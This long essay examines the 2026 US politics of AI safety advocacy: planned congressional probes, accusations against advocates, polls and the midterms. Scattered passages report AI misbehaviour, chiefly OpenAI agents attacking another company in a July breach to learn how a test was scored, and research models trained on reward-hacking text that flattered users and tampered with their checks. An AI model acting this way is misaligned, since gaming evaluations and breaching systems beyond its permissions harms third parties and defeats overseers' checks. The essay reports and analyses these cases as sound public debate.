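### What Congress plans to investigate

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and can issue subpoenas as the majority from 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the technology investigations that lawmakers say they want in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. As of 1 December, the ten most recent entries all name a company or its executives. In eight of them, lawmakers also question the conduct of a public official or agency. None of the ten names a safety advocate.

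Eight of the ten concern Nvidia, and none is about the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers want to know how the company's advanced chips reached China despite export controls, and why its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened. Four senior House Democrats asked the president what he knew, and when, about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next Speaker, promised to investigate Nvidia and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

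The other two entries are about different companies. Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 colleagues wrote to twelve contractors about how the Department of Homeland Security uses their technology. Another 37 House Democrats asked the government to investigate Google over a plan to stop schools from using its search engine if they disable AI for students.

These entries are better evidence of whom Democrats want to question about technology than of whom they blame for the breaches. Some emphasis on officials is to be expected from a party about to investigate the other party's administration. But two of the ten entries come from Republicans, so the criticism isn't purely partisan. In one, four Republicans question the government's role in Huang's return. In the other, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick seeks FBI and CIA briefings on Huang and testimony from the attorney general and Lutnick.

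Safety advocates therefore seem to have little to fear from the committees that Democrats will run, at least for now. But Ferguson's FTC can send METR a demand and continue its investigation whichever party controls Congress.

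## The case made against safety advocates in 2026, and the replies

Politicians, executives and commentators made many accusations against safety advocates in 2026, though no congressional committee seems likely to target them. Most of the accusations blame advocates for how the public reacted to their warnings. No prominent accuser seems to have blamed them for the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Only one accusation, that models learn to misbehave from what advocates write about AI, connects them to how AI itself behaves.

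### Do warnings lead to violence?

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old student from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). WTOP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that in May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and that his public defender said he had been having a mental health crisis. He was still awaiting a preliminary hearing in July.

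Altman first suggested that journalists were to blame for the attack on his home. Hours after it, he complained of an "incendiary" article, meaning a New Yorker investigation of his honesty, and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the suggestion unsubstantiated.

Within a week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed different rhetoric. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him describing "doomers" as an extreme group with a very dark view of humanity. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy"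 in the Clinton White House and later set up a group that spent heavily against politicians who opposed the crypto industry.

The suspect's history gives the charge some support. Fortune (2026) linked him to a December 2025 post on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The post read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." An account in his name had also discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack the "logical outcome" of the book's title. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in their offices after a reported threat from a man associated with Stop AI, another protest group.

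PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said that the suspect had posted 34 messages in about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. It also acknowledged that some of his activity had disappeared after the group blocked his account, which Lehane thought significant (Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026) has more of his interview). Outsiders therefore have to rely on the group's account for part of the record.

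Other evidence weakens the case against the advocates. Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that months earlier, the suspect had told podcast producers he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", although he called the idea impractical in a recorded interview. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive. So the suspect's fear may have come from writing about AI, but his example of how to act on it came from elsewhere. Violence over AI also does not require a fear of extinction. Shortly before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a sign that read "no data centers".

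Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and may come to think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares anti-AI extremists with the Islamic State and white supremacists, who also used visions of collapse to justify killing. These comparisons make her explanation of the violence plausible but don't show how often a warning about AI leads to an attack. Abrams also puts industry leaders, including Altman, first among those who spread apocalyptic talk.

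Lehane's critics made the same point less politely. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* recalled that Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". If Lehane is right about words, his argument also applies to those of Altman, his own chief executive.

The journalist Robert Wright (2026) argued in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither support nor mean to encourage, but that it is still legitimate to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely. He thought the suspect could have been driven as much by the sense that rich people were blocking any serious debate about regulation as by Yudkowsky's arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone if its development continues as it is, concedes part of the charge in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*,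 writing that it will become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats.

Advocates may well have contributed something to the suspect's state of mind. They have some control over the risk because they choose their words and moderate their forums, and it is fair to ask them to do both carefully. But blaming PauseAI for the firebombing is scapegoating, particularly when the blame comes from a company whose leader has made the same prediction to a far larger audience.

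### September: a resignation, an essay and a "hoax"

The attacks on advocates multiplied after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. More than 100 million people or accounts viewed the post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had received about one million.

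Coxon was junior, but some of his senior colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

Lichtenberg suggests that many Americans were ready to listen because they were already angry about data centres. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the danger.

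On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators placed within the companies and, eventually, international cooperation that would include China. He argued that competition could not justify letting AI's abilities advance faster than the means of controlling it. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. Around the same time, Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned and warned that time might be running out, and his former colleague Josh Engels announced that he had left to join METR, according to The Free Press Journal.

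President Trump responded on Monday with six posts on his social network. He called himself the "Hoax Buster", said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) also quotes him calling opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". In another post, he said that the people warning about AI had previously warned about climate change, and that Americans would "soon" find out who those people were working for (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports that he grouped the warnings with other "hoaxes" he attributed to "Radical Left" Democrats.

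This accusation is hard to assess because Trump did not say who was paying whom. The party label doesn't fit Cruz or Musk. The main harm he described was the risk that public opposition would drive data centres abroad. But opposition to them had become a majority view by March, six months before Coxon's post, and much of it concerned electricity bills. People who warn about extinction had contributed little to that opposition, so blaming them for it is close to pure scapegoating. Trump also has a financial interest. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his financial disclosures show he had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other technology companies.

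### Regulatory capture and the sales pitch

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Other critics argue that the rules would instead benefit those leaders through regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. Vice President JD Vance suggested that the campaign for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" for the largest companies, and Dossier, a newsletter hostile to safety advocates, accuses Amodei of trying to create a cartel.

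The economic argument is sound but limited. If a law required every developer to pay for a $10 million audit, it would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The large company could sincerely complain about the expense and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors. On this view, Trump and Vance can hardly both be right, since the same rules would not both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition.

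A related charge is that warnings are advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds capable of routine office work. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, observes that fear is "pretty effective marketing", although she thinks the fear may have been justified when Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public. Kate Klonick made a similar argument about how OpenAI described the July breach.

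The fullest reply comes from Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk. Alexander makes three arguments:

- Experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Besides the survey of 1,580 researchers, he cites people who gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, though it could have cost him $2 million.
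- The executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety.
- As a corporate plot, it would be a very stupid one.

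The 2013 conversation is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, since he is unlikely to have been preparing a marketing campaign eight years before founding the company. But it doesn't show whether his proposals would help Anthropic, because a person can sincerely want a rule that also benefits him. Alexander's first argument is also slightly overstated. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, yet he has just described Hinton leaving Google. Hinton did have an affiliation, though giving it up in order to speak makes his warning more believable.

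Political spending is also evidence against a plot. According to Wright, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against AI regulation. The super PAC supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Brockman was therefore funding opposition to the regulation that OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted as protection. But they could oppose strict state laws and still hope for a mild federal one, so his donation doesn't rule out regulatory capture.

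Anyone who suspects regulatory capture can check the rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies with less than $500 million in AI revenue, so it would do little to crush start-ups. Suspicion of Altman or Amodei is reasonable, because they have the power to shape a law and would gain from a favorable one. It makes little sense to suspect PauseAI or a university professor, who will never receive that benefit, but critics who use the charge to dismiss every warning accuse them too.

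### A funded network

David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. The phrase implies that rich donors manufactured the fear. Donors have certainly paid to spread it, and Sacks has his own super PAC.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make videos and other content about AI safety, and that its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in California required creators to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society. The video maker Drew Spartz said a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then reached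 10 million views.

Spartz took the word from a detail in Anthropic's research, but he chose it because it was more frightening, which is fair to criticise. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, also complains that money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from her subject.

"Manufactured" is still too strong a word. The largest burst of attention followed a resignation post by Coxon, who was probably giving up millions of dollars. Donors had already been spending for years when Leike and Sharma resigned, yet neither of them reached a tenth of Coxon's audience. Paid videos may have prepared some people to believe him, but data centres, layoffs and the July breach had also prepared them. Advocates did contribute to the fear, and they controlled how they spread it. Whether they deserve blame for that depends on whether the fear is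 justified, which we can't judge from their funding.

### Effective altruism

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes a more ideological version of the charge. In an essay for The Free Press, he argued that effective altruism is behind the panic and that its followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many people and donors in AI safety come from it. Sankar pointed to Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, who promised to protect humanity with his crypto fortune and is now serving 25 years in prison for stealing from customers.

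The idea spread within the government. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, attacked effective altruism by name, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Sankar has a point about concentration. Over the past decade, the movement's donors funded many recruits who went to work for AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. If Amodei's plan were adopted, the outside evaluators might well share friends, former employers and beliefs with the people they evaluated. Engels's move from DeepMind to METR shows how small the field is. A country that relied on such evaluators would have good reason to ask who chose them and who paid them.

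But an evaluator who can look inside a company does not control it. Executives and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Palantir's own suppliers control AI, and Sankar's complaint leaves their power intact. Bankman-Fried's crimes are also little evidence about whether an AI agent can escape from a test. The advocates are not a single sect, either. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders recently endorsed the same declaration on AI policy, and hardly anyone would call them effective altruists. The criticism of closed circles has grounds, but the claim about seizing control portrays a fairly weak group as the powerful one. Rothschild and colleagues found that people need to see a scapegoat as powerful, which may explain the claim's appeal.

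### Who was making the accusations

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated whether the September attacks were a spontaneous reaction or a campaign. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected and analysed more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

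All nine had been around for some time, and all rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR, since Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have a larger role.

Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. Johnston names two political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, along with the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", and acknowledges that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI.

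His method can't show how much of the criticism depended on the industry. He searched for attacks and then looked at who was making them most actively, which over-represents professionals. For example, if 50 people with industry ties posted 100 times each and 950 people without ties posted twice each, the industry group would account for 72% of the posts (5,000 of 6,900) but only 5% of the critics. A keyword search may also pick up posts that quote an accusation to rebut it.

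The timing is also ambiguous, because we would expect a sudden rise after 8 September whether political groups had coordinated the attacks or thousands of people had independently read Coxon's post and disliked it. Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who regard the warnings as industry hype. Johnston himself has a side in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025.

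Still, the industry links he describes are specific, and readers can check most of them. The rise in attacks also fits the prediction that opponents question advocates' motives when regulation has a real chance. This is weak evidence, because all talk about AI increased that week. A better test would be whether attacks on advocates grew faster than ordinary posts about AI.

### The companies that advocates helped to start

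A less fashionable accusation has the best evidence behind it. Safety advocates helped to create the companies they now warn about.

The link predates the chatbots. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised. Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders said they wanted to make AI safe, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, granted it $30 million and received a seat on its board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Tallinn led their first large funding round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's companies later invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and had been "critical in the decision to start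 openai". This history partly supports his claim, though he may have been teasing an opponent.

The donors expected someone to build powerful AI in any case and wanted careful people to be in charge of it. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that funding one also spread the technology. Moskovitz's $30 million was far less than the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. No one can know how AI would have developed without these people. The race might have started later, or the same companies might have grown up with fewer safety researchers.

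Founders and early funders do badly on the three questions, because they made a real contribution and had real power, at least at the start. If an Anthropic system caused a disaster, it would be fair to ask Tallinn and Moskovitz what they had expected their money to do. Yudkowsky's responsibility is more limited, since he mostly supplied ideas and introductions and has spent years telling people to stop. Someone who joined PauseAI in 2024 has no responsibility. The criticism becomes scapegoating when accusers blame advocates as a group for what some of them built, or blame an early donor more than the managers who run the company today.

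Many advocates agree with the charge. PauseAI supporters and other protesters have demonstrated against Anthropic, and Kokotajlo thinks the movement has been too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies. But he denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies.

### Criticism from people who don't trust the industry either

Philip Ball, a British science writer with no company to defend, is scathing about AI companies. In Prospect, he accepts that AI poses real dangers, including disinformation, stolen work, lost jobs and the power it gives to a few firms. But he objects that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on whether it will destroy humanity. He says journalists respond to them with awe, while linguists, social scientists and others who have studied AI's effects end up in the "sceptics box".

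Ball's argument is about framing rather than probabilities. He says boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power, so a debate between them doesn't challenge the industry's picture of itself. He quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that rules built around "a future fantasy" would distract governments from the technology that already exists. He also calls the idea of artificial general intelligence scientifically meaningless, because companies define it by whichever human abilities are commercially useful and technically achievable.

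This is fair criticism of how the news works. Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe was news, but it was only indirect evidence about what AI will do, and interviewers could have asked more about his reasons. The criticism is less convincing as a reply to the warnings. Ball spends some time on whether machines are conscious, but the argument that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues published in *Science* requires only that a system effectively pursue a badly specified goal, whether or not it is conscious. By September this was no longer hypothetical, since agents at OpenAI had already attacked another company to find out how a test was scored.

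Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can worry about both kinds of harm at once. Ball could still be right about governments, because legislatures have limited time. But the two sides want many of the same things. An independent audit of how a company tests its agents, for example, would help whether one fears extinction or another careless breach.

### Do pessimistic writings make AI worse?

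The remaining accusation comes from inside the field. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an essay called "Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models". A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and its developer then trains it to act as an AI assistant. If much of that text describes AI assistants as deceitful and hungry for power, the model may learn that this is how AI assistants behave. In that case, advocates who wrote thousands of pages about treacherous AI would have helped cause the behavior they warned about.

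Two experiments support the basic idea. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that said Claude often engages in reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. The model became more inclined to flatter users and sometimes tried to tamper with the test meant to check its work. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour.

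For "Alignment Pretraining" (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and varied the amount of training text about good and bad AI behaviour. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

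The mechanism is real, at least in small models, but that doesn't show that advocates have done any damage through it. The researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiments and could add as many as they liked, whereas advocates' essays are a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Novels and films about murderous machines are much more widely discussed, and Ball traces them back through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR* to *Frankenstein*. Nobody has shown that pessimistic writing contributed to the July breach. The agents' attention to how the test was scored is easier to explain by training that rewards high scores.

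Advocates can reduce whatever risk there is by marking technical discussions of AI deception, as some researchers already do, so that developers can filter them out. Turner's own remedies were mainly for developers, who can remove harmful text or add more about AI that behaves well. Developers choose their models' training data, and the experiments show them an easy way to improve it. A developer that trained a model on large numbers of pessimistic essays and then blamed the essayists for the result would be scapegoating them for its own choice of data.

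## What polls and the 2026 midterm elections show about blame

Ordinary Americans may not have agreed with the accusations against safety advocates. Pollsters surveyed thousands of people about AI during 2026, and in November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. The polls are good evidence that people distrusted AI companies and disliked how President Trump handled AI. They are weaker evidence about blame, because pollsters mostly asked what people feared or wanted, not who was at fault.

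### Opinion of AI and the companies

Quinnipiac University published one of the year's main polls on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and Gallup ran its yearly survey with Bentley University. Two more polls came out in October. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on one by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on one that Ipsos conducted for ABC and *The Washington Post*.

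| Survey of American adults | Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 March | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
| Gallup and Bentley | Not stated | Does AI do more harm, more good, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
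| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 49% bad, 50% good |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between these figures. Only Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and more than half of them did. Comparing answers to different questions can make hostility to AI appear to rise or fall. It appears to rise by 18 points if Gallup's 39% is compared with October's 57%, but to fall if the 55% who expected harm in their daily lives in March are compared with the 49% who called AI personally bad in October.

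Gallup also found that just 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" includes companies that merely use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as developers such as OpenAI. CBS News and YouGov asked about AI companies in a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people tended to doubt that these companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. They wanted companies and the government to manage it together, and most wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

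That view is about who should oversee AI from now on. People can want an institution to do this without blaming it for past harm.

People also distrusted AI companies before the breaches. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In it, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, 8% wanted to speed it up, and 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

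### Before and after July

To find out whether the July breach or the September resignations changed people's minds, we need polls that asked the same question before and after those events, but the clearest trends end before July. Quinnipiac's 55% was 11 points higher than its figure for April 2025. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. So opinion was already getting worse well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

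The share of Gallup respondents who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. It had been 40% in 2023, so the rise could be a return to earlier opinion. Trust in businesses fell from 31% to 27% over the year. Gallup's article doesn't give interview dates, so readers can't use it to judge the effect of a July event.

In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effect on the environment. That comparison probably covers opinion from before and after the breach, but a hacking incident seems unlikely to explain a rise in environmental concern.

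In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, compared with 65% who saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. The breach may well have contributed to the concern about hacking, but without an earlier result to compare, there is no way to tell how much.

### A rapid rise in importance

Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, tracks how important voters consider each of 39 issues. Mowshowitz relays an autumn post in which the firm's David Shor wrote that AI's importance to voters had increased as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz thinks public concern accelerated after the breach and reached a tipping point when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

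Even after that week, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor's comparison also doesn't show how large the rise was. It would hold for an issue whose score rose from 20 to 23 out of 100 over a year and then to 26 in a week.

A single week of viral news also doesn't reliably predict what people will care about later. Mowshowitz, who wants the issue to matter more, accepts that its importance was still low. Blue Rose could show whether the rise lasted by publishing the same ranking for November.

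Shor also reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". In the ABC poll, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People may easily agree that something is somewhat likely to be possible, so the lower figure is probably a better measure of how many are seriously worried.

### The question about advocates

None of these surveys reported a question about who was to blame for the breach, or about trust in safety advocates, outside evaluators or effective altruism. Other pollsters may have asked. Fox came fairly close in December 2025, when it asked who should oversee AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, but outside evaluators weren't among the answers Fox reported.

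People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust the advocates who warned about AI. If 73 of every 100 adults have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, all 73 might trust those advocates, or none might. Philip Ball and Kate Klonick distrust the companies and also criticize the warnings. A voter who associates the warnings with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would probably distrust both the companies and the advocates.

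About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Their agreement with the advocates' aims doesn't show that they trust the advocates either, because someone can hold that view without having heard of METR or ControlAI.

A pollster could measure trust by asking how far people believe what different groups say about AI's dangers. The groups could include company executives, employees who resigned, university scientists, outside evaluators and protest groups. People should be able to answer that they have never heard of a group. The list should also include an invented organisation, to show how many people rate names they don't know. The open question proposed for the hospital experiment would work equally well for measuring blame if people were asked it after reading a neutral description of the July breach.

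### Did Republicans follow the President?

On 14 September Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. A survey of 1,007 likely voters began the next day. *Trump and AI* (2026), which reports the results, does not name a sponsor.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of how Trump is handling his job | 37% | 4% | 32% | 77% |
| Approve of how he is handling AI policy | 19% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
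| Disapprove of how he is handling AI policy | 52% | 86% | 50% | 18% |
| Not sure about his AI policy | 29% | 10% | 36% | 42% |
| Prioritise safety in AI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Prioritise innovation in AI | 12% | 10% | 10% | 18% |

Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to put safety first. The gap could be due to chance, since the survey's margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and would be about 7 for a group a third that size. Far fewer Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy than of his presidency.

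Most Republicans who didn't approve of the President on AI were unsure rather than disapproving, and 69% of Republicans with an opinion approved. "Safety" was also easy to choose because it didn't commit respondents to a particular law. The results are consistent with a public that, at least on the Republican side, hadn't yet connected its wish for safety with its judgment of the President.

In the October AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) gives the same figure for the ABC poll. Part of this must be general dislike of Trump, because 95% of Democrats in the September survey disapproved of his whole presidency. The 67% therefore doesn't measure how many people blame the government for AI's dangers.

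Democrats and Republicans differed more clearly on other questions. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

A pollster would have to question the same Republicans before and after Trump's posts to show that he had changed their minds. Republicans might have moved towards him in the month after the CBS poll, which was taken days after the posts and found that views of AI didn't closely follow party. But CBS asked different questions, and the parties already differed in August on data centres, which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed in their communities. Gallup even recorded a larger fall in trust in businesses among Republicans (from 41% to 35%) than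 in any other political group, though possibly before Trump's posts.

Some Republican politicians apparently doubted that voters would follow him. Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns against it, had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but he lost. Both men moved from an unpopular position to a safer one, as Kent Weaver's theory of blame avoidance describes.

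### How much AI mattered in November

Andrew Chow wrote in *TIME* the day after the election that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win, and that pro-AI groups had struggled to win races despite their spending (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Voter surveys differ widely on how much the subject mattered, depending on how pollsters asked.

- The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
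- In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026).
- Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres either "crucial" or "a major factor".

All three can be right, because a voter who has to name one reason will probably name prices, but she can call half a dozen things crucial if the pollster asks about each in turn. About nine in ten voters in the AP poll said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, which makes 56% look less impressive.

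If Buchanan's figure is accurate, AI can't have decided much directly. Even if every voter in his 1% switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI, the gap between the parties would change by only two points. That could decide a close race, but it couldn't by itself explain why the Republican Senate candidate lost in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. However, people can misjudge their own motives, and AI may have reinforced a broader feeling that Trump sided with billionaires.

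*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (TPM, 2026), by a group of survey researchers, makes the best argument for a larger effect. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

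This doesn't establish whether voters' opposition to data centres came before their choice of candidate. Someone who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have heard the candidate attack data centres and come to agree. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates.

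Local ballot results were similar. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that places which voted for restrictions differed little by party. If both parties' supporters agree on an issue, it can't easily explain why one party won, unless that party's candidates were much closer to the voters' position.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centres in a poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an environmental group. The group has an interest in persuading Democrats that the subject wins elections, and people may prefer a party on one issue but vote on another. A month earlier, AP-NORC had found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

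The result can also be explained well without AI. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory to frustration with the economy and a rejection of Trump, and about two-thirds of voters in the AP poll said his policies had fuelled inflation. AI probably helped some Democrats slightly, but the evidence doesn't support crediting it for the result in either chamber.

Opposition to data centres wasn't mainly about AI safety either. When the August researchers asked people why they opposed them, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, so safety advocates can't claim that voters who rejected a data centre were endorsing their warnings about loss of control.

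### What the campaign money bought

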